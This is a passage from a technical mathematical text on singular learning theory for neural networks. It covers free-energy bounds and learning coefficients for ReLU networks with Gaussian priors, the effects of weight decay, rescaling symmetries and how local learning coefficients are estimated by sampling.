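Bounding the means makes Λ_n converge again in Hartigan's mixture, but it is not enough when the alternative allows an arbitrary distribution of means instead of a single extra component. Zhang and Volgushev prove that, in this larger model with bounded means, the likelihood ratio converges exactly when the true distribution of means is supported on finitely many values. If the support is infinite, one can perturb the true distribution in any number J of independent directions, and the likelihood ratio for those perturbations alone has a limit that grows without bound as J increases.

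### Growth rates by model and prior

The last column of this table gives minus the logarithm of ∫ exp(−nK)φ dw at n = 10,000. Parameters without a stated prior have a standard normal prior, except p, which is uniform between 0 and 1. The bump has s = τ = 1.

| Model and truth | Prior | Growth of F_n − nS_n | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bump, truth zero | a normal, σ_a = 1 | ½ log n | 4.1 |
| Bump, truth zero | a normal, σ_a = 3 | (1/6) log n + ½ log log n | 1.9 |
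| Mean b/(1 + a²)^(3/2), truth 0 | a standard normal | ½ log n | 3.4 |
| Mean b/(1 + a²)^(3/2), truth 0 | a Cauchy | (1/6) log n | 1.6 |
| Mean (a, ab), truth (0, 1) | b standard normal | √n | 106.4 |
| Mean (a, ab), truth (0, 1) | b Cauchy | (3/2) log n | 14.3 |
| Mean (a, ab), truth (0, 1) | b uniform on [−10, 10] | n/202 | 61.0 |
| Normal mixture, truth N(0, 1) | μ standard normal | ½ log n − log log n | 3.0 |

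## ReLU networks with Gaussian priors

A ReLU network's loss need not be analytic in the weights, so neither the standard theory nor the theorem for polynomial losses applies to it directly. An upper bound on the free energy is still easy to prove for any model and any prior, but a matching lower bound is much harder to prove.

### The upper bound

Let W be any set of parameters with positive prior probability, and let ρ be the probability density on W proportional to exp(−nK)φ. Integrating only over W makes the marginal likelihood smaller, so

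log ∫ exp(−nK_n) φ dw ≥ log ∫_W exp(−nK) φ dw + log ∫_W exp(−n(K_n − K)) ρ dw.

By Jensen's inequality, the last term is at least −n ∫_W (K_n − K) ρ dw. At each fixed parameter K_n has average K, so this quantity has average zero. Hence

E[F_n] ≤ nS − log ∫_W exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw.

We can exchange the two averages here because E|f| ≤ K + 2 for any pair of densities and K exp(−nK) is bounded. The argument uses neither compactness nor analyticity, so it covers Gaussian priors on R^d. If E[f²] is at most a constant times K on W, and n ∫ Kρ dw stays bounded, then the mean-zero term has bounded variance, and the same bound holds for F_n itself, with nS_n in place of nS and an extra O_p(1) term.

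The bound is useful even when no parameter gives the truth. Two ReLU neurons approach a step function with K = 1/(12s) and squared norm about 4s. Choosing W as a small box around these weights costs about n/(12s) + 2s/σ², plus a multiple of log n for the volume of the box. The best choice is s = σ√(n/24), which gives

E[F_n] ≤ nS + √(2n/3)/σ + O(log n).

At the other extreme, λ can be zero. Take the single neuron v max(0, ux + b), with inputs between 0 and 1 and the zero function as the truth. The wedge b ≤ 0, u + b ≤ 0, where the neuron is always silent, spans 135 degrees of the (u, b) plane, so it has probability 3/8 under a Gaussian prior with equal variances. Since E[F_n] − nS is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, it is never negative, and so

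0 ≤ E[F_n] − nS ≤ log(8/3) ≈ 0.98 for every n.

An analytic K cannot behave like this, because it cannot vanish on an open set unless it vanishes everywhere.

### Networks larger than the truth

Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023) apply the Jensen bound to deep networks in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*. They assume that a smaller ReLU network, the true network, generates the data with Gaussian noise. The model has the same inputs and outputs as the true network and at least as many layers. Each of its hidden layers is at least as wide as the corresponding hidden layer of the true network, and any extra layers are at least as wide as the true network's last hidden layer.

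Their set W contains parameters of a particular form. Spare neurons have negative incoming weights and biases, so they output zero and their outgoing weights can take any value. The extra layers receive non-negative numbers, and with positive weights and biases their ReLU units act on these numbers as linear functions. The final layer then inverts the linear map that the extra layers produce. Only the weights that carry the true function have to be accurate to within 1/√n, while all the others range over fixed intervals. On W the product nK is bounded, and the volume of W is at least a constant times n^(−λ̄), where 2λ̄ is the number of weights and biases that must be accurate. Therefore

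E[F_n] ≤ nS + λ̄ log n + C.

If the inputs are bounded or non-negative, λ̄ is half the number of parameters in the data-generating network, regardless of how many extra layers or neurons the model has. Otherwise, a spare neuron in the first hidden layer cannot always output zero, so its outgoing weights to the neurons that reproduce the data-generating network must be small. This adds half the number of such weights to λ̄. The proof requires only that the inputs have a finite second moment and that the prior density has a positive minimum on the bounded set W, as a Gaussian density does.

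Suppose the true network has two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output, so it has 3·3 + 4 = 13 parameters. Let the model have three hidden layers of ten neurons each, which gives it 30 + 110 + 110 + 11 = 261 parameters. For bounded inputs, the theorem gives λ ≤ 6.5, while half the model's parameter count is 130.5. At a million observations, the corresponding penalties λ log n are about 90 and 1,803. For unbounded inputs of both signs, the seven spare neurons in the first layer raise the bound to 10.

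The rescaling symmetry lowers these bounds, because the essential weights can stay close to any point on a bounded piece of a true parameter's orbit, not just to the true parameter itself. If every true hidden neuron has non-zero incoming and outgoing weights, this frees one direction per neuron. In the example, λ is then at most (13 − 3)/2 = 5.

Nagayasu and Watanabe conclude that E[G_n] ≤ λ̄/n + o(1/n), provided that the generalization error has an asymptotic expansion. Without that assumption, adding up the increments of the free energy still gives

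E[G_0] + … + E[G_(n−1)] = E[F_n] − nS ≤ λ̄ log n + C.

So the generalization error, averaged over all sample sizes below n, is at most of order (log n)/n.

### Bounds at a single sample size

*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* combines Nagayasu and Watanabe's estimate with a bound that holds at each sample size. It replaces the posterior with a Gibbs posterior, whose density is proportional to φ(w) times exp(−ω · sum of squared errors) for some learning rate ω > 0. Let B bound the network's outputs, let σ_ε² be the noise variance, and set L = 32B² + 4σ_ε². Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared distance from the true function under the Gibbs posterior is at most

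2/( (1 − ωL/2) ωn ) · ( λ̄ log n + log(2/δ) + C ).

The theorem assumes a compact parameter set, a continuous and positive prior, and ω below 2/L. A Gaussian prior on R^d violates the compactness assumption. It also makes the outputs unbounded, but clipping them at ±B makes them bounded again. The proof then works for every w in R^d, and clipping never moves a prediction further from a truth within the bounds.

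The condition on ω excludes the ordinary posterior, because the limit 2/L = 1/(16B² + 2σ_ε²) is always smaller than the ordinary posterior's ω = 1/(2σ_ε²). With B = σ_ε = 1, the learning rate ω must be below 1/18, whereas the ordinary posterior has ω = 1/2. The best leading term is then 144 λ̄ (log n)/n, at ω = 1/36, compared with a squared distance of about 2λ/n that the λ/n law would give.

Bhattacharya, Pati and Yang (2016), in *Bayesian fractional posteriors*, show why a smaller power of the likelihood makes the problem easier. At a fixed parameter and for 0 < α < 1,

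E[ exp(−αnK_n(w)) ] = exp( −n(1−α) D_α(w) ),

where D_α is the Rényi divergence of order α, which is positive unless the model at w is the truth. Using this, they bound the average of D_α under the fractional posterior by the prior probability near the truth, with no condition on the size of the parameter space. For a ReLU network with a Gaussian prior, the set W then gives a bound of order λ̄ (log n)/((1−α)n), without any clipping.

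At α = 1, the right-hand side of the identity is 1 for every parameter, no matter how badly it fits. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite an example in which the ordinary posterior concentrates at a fixed distance from the truth, even though the prior gives positive probability to every Kullback-Leibler neighbourhood of the truth. The ordinary posterior therefore needs some control over how many different functions the model can produce.

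Kong and Kim (2024), in *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors*, prove that the posterior concentrates for ReLU networks with independent Gaussian priors and the ordinary likelihood. They clip the network's outputs and assume that the true function has p inputs and smoothness β. The rate is n^(−β/(2β+p)), up to a power of log n, which is close to the best possible. Earlier proofs needed sparse or heavy-tailed priors, or uniform priors on a growing range, partly because the approximating networks had weights that grew with n. Kong and Kim construct approximations with bounded weights, and a Gaussian prior puts enough probability near them for the proof to work. But the depth and width of their network increase with n, so the result does not determine λ for a fixed network.

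### Finitely many possible inputs

For a network of fixed size, one case allows a complete proof. Suppose that the input takes only the values x_1, …, x_M, with positive probabilities π_1, …, π_M, and that the noise has variance one. Let Δ_j(w) be the difference between the network's output and the true output at x_j. Then

K(w) = ½ Σ_j π_j |Δ_j(w)|².

The weights determine which hidden neurons are active at each of the M inputs. These activation patterns divide R^d into finitely many regions, each defined by polynomial inequalities in the weights. Within a region, the network's output at each input is a polynomial in the weights, so K is too. For one neuron with a scalar input and a bias, the M lines ux_j + b = 0 divide the (u, b) plane into 2M sectors.

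The random part involves only finitely many quantities. Let n_j be the number of observations at x_j and E_j the sum of their noise terms, and set R_n = Σ_j |E_j|²/n_j. The two-sided bound for polynomial losses carries over: with probability tending to one,

nK/4 − R_n ≤ nK_n ≤ 3nK + R_n for every w in R^d at once.

Given the inputs, R_n has a chi-squared distribution with M degrees of freedom for each output, so it is bounded in probability.

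It remains to find V(t). The compactification proof for polynomial K works on each region separately if we resolve the polynomials that define the region's boundary together with K. In each chart the region then becomes a union of orthants, and the surfaces at infinity still contribute no poles. A region that touches W_0 contributes a term of the usual form, or a positive constant, with λ = 0, if K is zero on an open part of the region. If K approaches zero on a region only at infinity, the region's contribution is smaller than every power of t. Adding these finitely many terms shows that the free energy formula holds for ReLU networks of any depth, with a Gaussian prior on all the weights, whenever W_0 is not empty.

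The value of λ depends on the set of possible inputs. Let the model be v max(0, ux + b) and the truth max(0, x − ½). If the inputs are 0, ½ and 1, the true output is non-zero only at 1, so the parameters in W_0 satisfy a single equation, v(u + b) = ½, and λ = ½. If the inputs are 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1, the outputs at ¾ and 1 fix both uv and vb, so λ = 1. λ is also 1 for inputs spread uniformly between 0 and 1.

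The remainder R_n has average M for a network with one output, so the proof fails in the limit of infinitely many inputs. It is also of little practical use when M is finite but large, because it requires many observations of each input. For example, there are about 10^1888 possible 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images with 256 levels.

### Fluctuations with continuous inputs

With continuous inputs, neurons that nearly cancel are a greater difficulty than unbounded rescaling orbits, because they can fit noise even when all the weights are bounded. One can represent each orbit by its balanced point, and the orbit integral then penalizes large products of incoming and outgoing norms exponentially.

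Suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and three spare neurons have slopes s, −2s and s. Together, the neurons can compute a tent of half-width η and height sη at any position. Tents over disjoint intervals depend on different observations, so their fits to the noise are independent. If s has a fixed bound, a tent needs a half-width of at least about n^(−1/3), up to powers of log n, to reach the height that best fits the noise. About n^(1/3) such tents fit side by side. The best one raises the log-likelihood by half the largest of that many squared standard normal variables, which is about (1/3) log n.

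The supremum of the normalized fluctuation ξ_n² therefore diverges on a bounded set of weights, whereas it stays bounded on such a set for analytic networks that meet the standard conditions. Other networks behave similarly when their weights are unbounded. Fukumizu's *Likelihood ratio of unidentifiable models and multilayer neural networks* proves that the likelihood ratio grows at least like log n when a network has two or more redundant hidden units. A lower bound on F_n that allows for the largest fluctuation everywhere is thus weaker by a multiple of log n, so it no longer determines λ.

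### The leading term

Averages work better than suprema here. Suppose the inputs are uniform on a cube and the network has L layers of weights, one output, unit-variance Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior. Assume again that W_0 is not empty.

V(t) has its usual form in this setting. The network is linear in x on each of finitely many polytopes, and the corners of these polytopes are rational functions of the weights. Integrating the squared error over them makes K a ratio of polynomials on each of finitely many regions of R^d. For the neuron v max(0, ux + b) with truth zero, for example,

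K = v²(u + b)³/(6u) when −u < b < 0.

The compactification argument also works for such functions if one resolves the denominators too. V(t) then behaves like t^λ (−log t)^(m−1), where λ may be zero.

For the lower bound on F_n, divide the parameters into three groups.

- **Large weights.** Parameters with norm above R_n, a suitable multiple of √(log n), contribute on average no more than their prior probability, which is below n^(−λ).
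- **Smaller weights with a clear loss.** Let B bound the difference Δ between the network and the truth when the norm is at most R_n. B² is then at most of order (log n)^L. The Rényi identity with α = ½ gives

  E[ exp(−nK_n/2) ] = ( E[exp(−Δ²/8)] )^n ≤ exp( −nK/(4 + B²/2) ).

A grid with polynomially many points covers the ball finely enough that K_n hardly changes between neighbouring points. Markov's inequality, applied at each grid point, then shows that with probability tending to one, every parameter in the ball has nK_n ≥ nK/(2 + B²/4) − C log n. The likelihood ratio is therefore below n^(−λ) wherever K exceeds a large enough multiple of (log n)^(L+1)/n. For the remaining parameters in the ball, where K is smaller, the likelihood ratio averages to one, so their expected contribution is at most V(C′(log n)^(L+1)/n), which is of order n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1+(L+1)λ).

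Together with the Jensen bound on a large fixed ball, this gives

λ log n − (m − 1 + (L+1)λ) log log n − O_p(1) ≤ F_n − nS_n ≤ λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1).

So the coefficient of log n is correct for ReLU networks with a Gaussian prior on R^d and uniform inputs on a cube. The multiplicity remains undetermined, and the gap between the two bounds is large at realistic sample sizes. With one hidden layer and a million observations, λ log n is 13.8λ, while the bounds differ by 7.9λ plus a bounded term.

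### The missing step

A proof of the full formula would have to show that parameters with nK between a constant and (log n)^(L+1) contribute at most a constant times n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). In the analytic theory, this bound follows from the factor a(x, u) that remains after dividing the log-likelihood ratio by a product of powers. ReLU networks with continuous inputs do not satisfy the analyticity condition behind that step. Dividing a tent function by the square root of its loss and letting the tent narrow gives functions with no limit in mean square, so no continuous a(x, u) can describe them.

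The tents themselves are probably negligible. Near three cancelling neurons with a common breakpoint and slopes s, −2s and s, a loss below t requires the total slope and the total offset to be at most of order √t. The remaining tent has a loss of order η³, so η must be at most of order t^(1/3). The local learning coefficient is therefore ½ + ½ + ⅓ = 4/3. Even after multiplying by the largest gain from noise, about n^(1/3), the contribution of these parameters is of order 1/n times that of silent spare neurons, up to powers of log n. But neurons can cancel in many other ways, and a proof needs an estimate of this kind for all of them.

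The same example affects the calculation of λ. For networks with one hidden layer and a compactly supported prior, Aoyagi groups the neurons by the inputs on which they are active, treats each group as a linear network and adds up the coefficients. For the truth max(0, x − ½) and a single neuron this gives λ = 1, which agrees with the direct calculation. But the derivation seems to hold the sets of active inputs fixed while the weights vary. At the three cancelling neurons, a linear treatment gives a local coefficient of 1 instead of 4/3 because it does not account for how the breakpoints move.

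There is little numerical evidence. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) estimates local learning coefficients at five parameters of ReLU networks that compute the zero function, and compares them with the eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian. The networks have one hidden layer of 5 or 10 neurons, or five layers of 3 to 7. The results do not clearly support the paper's main theorem, which assumes an analytic loss, and the paper leaves ReLU networks to future work. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) says that even for analytic activations, broadly applicable formulas for λ in networks with one hidden layer are still largely unknown.

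## Weight decay that grows with the sample size

A Gaussian prior with a fixed variance σ² loses influence as observations accumulate. Let L_n(w) be the average loss −(1/n) Σ log p(X_i|w). Up to a constant, minus the logarithm of the posterior density is

nL_n(w) + ‖w‖²/(2σ²),

and only the first term grows with n. People who train networks with weight decay often minimize an average loss instead,

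L_n(w) + (μ/2)‖w‖²,

and keep μ the same for datasets of any size. Multiplying by n shows that this penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior with variance 1/(nμ), which shrinks as the sample grows. For μ = 0.01 and a million observations, its standard deviation is 0.01. Conversely, a fixed prior corresponds to a decay strength of 1/(nσ²), which tends to zero.

With μ fixed, large samples drive the parameters towards the minima of the penalized loss

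H(w) = K(w) + (μ/2)‖w‖².

H tends to infinity with ‖w‖, so if K is continuous, H has a compact, non-empty minimum set, even when K approaches zero only at infinity. As before, the part of the marginal likelihood from ‖w‖ > R is on average at most the prior probability of that region, but that probability is now roughly exp(−nμR²/2). The main term is roughly exp(−nH_min), where H_min is the minimum of H. Any fixed R with R² > 2H_min/μ is therefore large enough for all large n, whereas with a fixed prior the radius had to grow like √(log n).

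In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, let u_j be the incoming weights and bias of neuron j, and v_j its outgoing weights. On the neuron's rescaling orbit, the penalty is smallest at the balanced point |u_j| = |v_j|, where it equals μ|u_j||v_j|, so every penalized minimum is balanced. At such a minimum, an idle neuron has all its weights equal to zero, because nonzero weights would increase the penalty without improving the fit.

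The penalty has to include the biases. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* notes that ordinary training commonly leaves them out. If they are left out, a neuron with u = v = 0 can have any bias without changing the penalized loss, so the set of minimizers is unbounded again.

### Two penalized weights

Take the regression y = abx + noise again, with true product 1. Completing the square gives

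H(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)² + (μ/2)(a² + b²)
= μ − μ²/2 + (μ/2)(a − b)² + ½(ab − 1 + μ)².

For μ between 0 and 1, both squares vanish exactly at a = b = ±√(1 − μ), so the hyperbola shrinks to two points. The Hessian there has eigenvalue 2 − 2μ in the direction (1, 1) and 2μ in the direction (1, −1). Both are positive, so λ rises from 1/2 to 1, the regular value for two parameters. (Here λ is the volume exponent of H above its minimum.)

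At μ = 1 the two minima merge at the origin and

H = ½ + ½(a − b)² + ½a²b².

For H to be within t of its minimum, |a − b| must be at most of order √t, and |a| at most of order t^(1/4). The area of this region is of order t^(3/4), so λ = 3/4 and m = 1. For μ > 1 the origin is still the only minimum, and the Hessian there has eigenvalues μ − 1 and μ + 1, so λ is 1 again.

In *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) find the same minima for the loss (x − w_2w_1x)² plus a penalty on the two squared weights. When they penalize the squared product instead, the minima form the whole hyperbola ab = 1/(1 + μ) in the notation used here. A penalty that depends only on the function shrinks the estimate but leaves the set of minima unbounded.

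### What the penalty costs

The minimizer is no longer a true parameter. For μ < 1 its product is 1 − μ, and K there is μ²/2. The generalization error tends to μ²/2, whereas under a fixed prior it falls like 1/(2n). With μ = 0.01, the bias μ²/2 exceeds 1/(2n) after about 10,000 observations.

The free energy also changes form. The density of a Gaussian with variance 1/(nμ) contains a factor n^(d/2), which adds −(d/2) log n to F_n. This cancels the usual λ log n when λ = d/2 and outweighs it when λ is smaller. Let Ĥ_n be the minimum of K_n + (μ/2)‖w‖². In the two-weight example

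F_n = nS_n + nĤ_n + (λ − 1) log n + O_p(1).

F_n − nS_n now grows linearly, like n(μ − μ²/2), and has no log n term except at μ = 1, where the term is −¼ log n. For μ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, with K in place of K_n, the difference is about 102, compared with 5.7 under a fixed standard normal prior. At this sample size the prior's standard deviation is 0.1, so the best weights lie ten standard deviations from zero. The increments of F_n also no longer give the generalization error, because the prior changes with n and Z_(n+1)/Z_n is not a predictive density.

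A decay strength μ_n that tends to zero slowly enough avoids part of this drawback. Near a balanced point, the posterior variance along the hyperbola is about 1/(2nμ_n), which tends to zero if nμ_n tends to infinity. The bias μ_n²/2 stays of order 1/n if μ_n is at most of order 1/√n. With μ_n = 1/√n, the posterior therefore concentrates at the two balanced true parameters and the generalization error is still of order 1/n, although F_n gains a term of about √n. Under a fixed prior, nμ_n is constant, so the posterior stays spread out along the hyperbola.

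The same trade-off exists in optimization. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) shows that gradient descent with constant decay can fail to reach a minimizer of the original loss, even as the learning rate falls to zero. In the paper's quadratic example, gradient descent does converge to the true minimum when the decay strength is proportional to the learning rate.

### Symmetries that remain

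A squared-norm penalty cannot remove symmetries that preserve the norm. Suppose M linear neurons produce the slope ⟨w_1, w_2⟩, where w_1 and w_2 are vectors in R^M. Applying the same rotation to both vectors changes neither the slope nor the penalty. With the true slope again equal to 1, completing the square as before gives the following values.

| Decay strength | Minimum set | λ | λ for M = 10 |
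|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0 | ⟨w_1, w_2⟩ = 1, unbounded for every M | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 0 < μ < 1 | w_1 = w_2, on a sphere of squared radius 1 − μ | (M + 1)/2 | 5.5 |
| μ = 1 | origin | 3M/4 | 7.5 |
| μ > 1 | origin | M | 10 |

For 0 < μ < 1 and M > 1 the model is still singular, but its minimum set is a smooth compact surface and H grows quadratically away from it.

Kunin and colleagues prove the analogous result for linear autoencoders, which compress m-dimensional data to k numbers and reconstruct the data from them. Without a penalty, any invertible k × k matrix can act on the compressed representation without changing the loss. The penalty reduces this group to the orthogonal matrices and makes the encoder the transpose of the decoder at every critical point. Their synthetic experiment uses m = 20 and k = 10, which gives the network 400 weights. They count 100 flat directions at the minimum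 without the penalty and 45 with it, so λ rises from 150 to 177.5, still below the regular value of 200. According to *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020), penalizing the hidden units by different amounts removes the remaining rotations and leaves only reflections at the global minima.

ReLU networks have another family of equally good minima. A neuron can split into k copies, with the weights of copy j equal to the original weights times √ρ_j, where the shares ρ_j add up to one. This preserves the function and the total squared norm. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* shows that under the uniform distribution on such splits, the shares follow a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to ½. For thin tubes around the set of splits, the paper finds parameters of (p + 1)/2 instead,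 where p is the number of inputs.

The second value looks wrong because the proof lets the tube's cross-section grow with the norm of each copy. A thin tube of constant width has nearly the same cross-section everywhere, so the parameters stay at ½. With one input and no biases, the rotation symmetry of the linear model confirms this. The difference matters in practice because parameters of ½ favour uneven splits, while large parameters favour nearly equal ones.

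### Jumps in deeper networks

With three weights in a chain, the penalized loss is ½(w_1w_2w_3 − 1)² + (μ/2)(w_1² + w_2² + w_3²). For a given product z > 0, the penalty is smallest when all three weights have absolute value z^(1/3), which leaves

½(z − 1)² + (3μ/2) z^(2/3).

The origin is a local minimum for every μ > 0. Non-zero local minima exist for μ below about 0.472, but their objective value is lower than the origin's only for μ below about 0.397. As μ rises past 0.397, the product of the weights at the global minimum jumps from ½ to 0, whereas with two weights it falls continuously to 0.

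Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, find the same contrast in linear networks with many inputs and outputs. As the penalty weakens, the network learns the singular directions of the data one at a time. It learns them continuously if it has one hidden layer and in jumps if it has two or more. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows that with two or more hidden layers, training can stay trapped at a lower rank even after a higher rank has become better.

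The jump also breaks the relatively finite variance condition. For a penalized loss, the natural version of this condition requires the variance of the log-likelihood ratio between each parameter and a minimizer to be at most a constant multiple of the excess of H over its minimum. This holds for two weights if the inputs have a finite fourth moment, because the variance is then at most a constant times (ab − 1 + μ)². At the jump, the zero function and the function with slope ½ have equal penalized loss, but their log-likelihood ratio has a variance of at least ¼ per observation. With 10,000 observations, the log odds between them have a standard deviation of at least 50, so noise in the sample usually puts nearly all the posterior mass on one of them.

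### How fast training balances the weights

Under gradient flow, the continuous-time limit of gradient descent, the penalized two-weight loss satisfies

d(a² − b²)/dt = −2μ(a² − b²).

Without the penalty, the imbalance a² − b² never changes. With it, the imbalance decays exponentially, but slowly if μ is small. *Minnorm training* (2018) illustrates this trade-off on a two-weight chain. After 20,000 epochs, training with a penalty of 0.05 had led to a point clearly off the set of perfect fits, while training with a penalty of 0.005 had reached that set but was still moving slowly towards balance. *On regularization of gradient descent, layer imbalance and flat minima* (2020) describes the same two phases for longer chains, in which the loss first falls and the weights then drift slowly along the minima.

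*A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* proves that exactly one rescaling of a network's weights minimizes their squared norm, since the squared norm is strictly convex in the logarithms of the scaling factors. Yet in the paper's experiments, networks with 392 parameters trained with weight decay never reached this minimum, possibly because balancing is slow.

One can also rescale the weights directly. Lebeurrier and colleagues choose the rescaling that brings training closest to gradient descent on the products of weights along paths. When applied only at initialization, their method reached the baseline's accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 1.5 times fewer epochs. On toy examples, minimizing the norm or any of several measures of sharpness gives the same rescaling, but in larger networks the rescalings differ.

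### Sampled posteriors under a fixed prior

*On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (March 2026) uses fixed Gaussian priors with the summed loss, so its experiments do not use the shrinking prior. The largest run drew 10 million posterior samples from 10,000 independent chains. The network had four hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and the data were 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise.

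Weights between hidden layers had distributions close to their Gaussian prior, which the paper calls prior conformity, while weights in the first and last layers were more concentrated or had several peaks. The weights remained correlated in complicated ways, so prior conformity doesn't mean that the data had no effect on the posterior.

In the linear model with M neurons, the distribution of a single weight can be close to its prior even when the data fix the slope. At a fixed slope, the variance of each weight converges to the prior variance more slowly than the paper's error term of order 1/M² implies. If the slope is zero, the total squared norm divided by σ² has a chi-squared distribution with 2M − 2 degrees of freedom, so each weight has variance σ²(1 − 1/M).

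Predictive performance improved only slowly after about 10 to 20 chains. This is encouraging for prediction, but it cannot show that so few chains cover the posterior, because chains at different points of an orbit make identical predictions.

In a benchmark with networks of about 700 parameters, sampling gave the best average log predictive density on all four regression datasets. On the concrete-strength data it scored 0.04, compared with −0.51 for an ensemble of ten separately trained networks. It also had the lowest root mean squared error on three of the four datasets. On CIFAR-10, with a network of 76,106 parameters, sampling was only slightly more accurate than the ensemble (82.7% against 82.2%) and took about a quarter more computing time.

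### Rescaling to tighten PAC-Bayes bounds

The form of the bound explains why the rescalings of Rouchouse and colleagues typically halved their PAC-Bayes bounds. For losses between 0 and 1, a well-tuned bound of this type exceeds the average training loss by about √(D/(2n)), where D is the divergence of the posterior from the prior. Dividing D by four therefore roughly halves the bound when the training loss is small.

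Consider a neuron with p incoming weights and biases, u, and q outgoing weights, v. Multiplying u by c and dividing v by c changes the part of D that depends on c to

( c² E|u|² + E|v|²/c² ) / (2σ²) − (p − q) log c.

Setting the derivative to zero gives

c² E|u|² − E|v|²/c² = σ²(p − q).

The exact posterior under a Gaussian prior satisfies this relation with c = 1, so rescaling cannot improve it. Approximate posteriors centred on trained weights usually do not satisfy the relation. If p is much larger than q, the best rescaling enlarges the incoming weights until their mean square is close to or above the prior variance. The algorithm solves this equation for one neuron at a time and converges to the optimum from any starting point.

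The experiments on MNIST used fully connected networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million parameters and 55,000 training images. The prior had standard deviation 1, and the approximate posterior had standard deviation 0.03 around the trained weights. The network for CIFAR-10 was convolutional, with about 5.2 million parameters and 86% test accuracy. Rescaling lowered some bounds from above 1, where they do not constrain the error rate, to below 1.

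## Local learning coefficients on unbounded minimum sets

People who apply singular learning theory to trained networks usually estimate the local learning coefficient at the trained weights w* rather than the global λ. The local coefficient depends only on K near w*. For a local minimum w* of K, let V_r(t) be the volume of the set of parameters within distance r of w* where K is below K(w*) + t. A closed ball is compact, so if K is analytic, the standard theory gives V_r(t) an exponent λ and a multiplicity m.

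The exponent can depend on the ball's radius r. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that enlarging the ball cannot raise the exponent, because a region's exponent is the smallest local exponent inside it. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* proves that the exponent stops changing once the ball is small enough, and defines the local learning coefficient as this limiting value. In the earlier example K = a⁴b², a ball around (1, 0) has exponent 1/2 if its radius is below 1 and 1/4 if its radius is larger.

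The definition depends only on what happens inside the ball, so the behavior of K at infinity does not affect the local learning coefficient. A prior that is continuous and positive at w* does not affect it either, because its density lies between two positive constants on a small ball around w*.

### Constant along orbits

Let T be the rescaling that multiplies a neuron's p incoming weights and bias by c, divides its q outgoing weights by c, and leaves all other weights alone. T is linear and invertible, it preserves K, and it multiplies volumes by c^(p−q). It maps the ball of radius r around w* to an ellipsoid around Tw*. With C the larger of c and 1/c, this ellipsoid contains the ball of radius r/C around Tw* and lies inside the ball of radius rC. Writing V′ for volumes around Tw*, we get

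V′_{r/C}(t) ≤ c^(p−q) V_r(t) ≤ V′_{rC}(t).

For small r, both outer volumes have the exponents at Tw*, so λ and m are the same at w* and Tw*. The argument does not use analyticity, so it applies to ReLU networks wherever the exponents exist.

The constant in front of t^λ does change. In the model y = abx + noise with true product 1, a small ball of radius r around (c, 1/c) gives

V_r(t) ≈ 4r √(2t) / √(c² + 1/c²).

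At c = 10 this volume is about seven times smaller than at c = 1. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) prove that the coefficient is invariant under any smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse. Their proof uses upper and lower bounds on the Jacobian determinant, which hold near a single parameter but may fail along a whole unbounded orbit.

Two parameters on different orbits can have different local coefficients even if they compute the same function. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* calculates the coefficients for the model UVx with three inputs, two hidden neurons, ten outputs and a true matrix of rank one. The coefficient is 7 at a true parameter where V has rank one and 10.5 at another where V has rank two.

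### From local values to the global λ

If the prior is positive everywhere, the global λ is at most the local coefficient at any true parameter. It equals the smallest local coefficient if distant parameters change V(t) by at most a constant factor, which holds for polynomial losses with a Gaussian prior. In the model of a bump that moves away from the data, every local coefficient is 1/2, but the global λ can be 1/6.

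### The sampling estimator

To estimate the local coefficient, Lau and colleagues draw parameters from a density proportional to

exp( −nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² ), with β = 1/log n.

Here L_n is the average loss on the data. The factor β, called the inverse temperature, weakens the influence of the data, and the Gaussian factor holds the samples near w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · ( average of L_n(w) over the samples − L_n(w*) ).

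To see why this works, put K in place of the sample loss and write s = nβ. The normalizing integral is then roughly Z(s) = C s^(−λ) (log s)^(m−1), and the average of sK is

−s · d log Z/ds = λ − (m−1)/log s.

For a million observations, s is about 72,000, so each unit of multiplicity above one lowers the estimate by about 0.09. Sampling noise also shifts the estimate. At β = 1 this shift does not shrink as n grows, but at β = 1/log n it falls like 1/√(log n).

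The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes noisy gradient steps

Δw = (ε/2) ( −nβ∇L_B(w) + γ(w* − w) ) + N(0, ε),

where L_B is the average loss on a small random batch and ε is the step size. Lau and colleagues tested the method on linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, setting γ = 1 and discarding the first 90% of each chain. The estimates agreed closely with Aoyagi's formula. That formula gives the global λ, however, and at a randomly chosen true parameter the local coefficient can be larger, as in the example with values 7 and 10.5. *From Global to Local* (2025) calculates the local coefficient itself for generic parameters of linear networks. This requires solving a sequence of integer optimization problems, which limits the comparison to networks of about 10,000 parameters.

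For a ReLU network with ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of twenty neurons, Lau and colleagues compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses the full dataset and corrects its numerical errors. The two agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 observations. Both used γ = 1, so the comparison would not reveal an error caused by the Gaussian factor.

### The Gaussian factor has no edge

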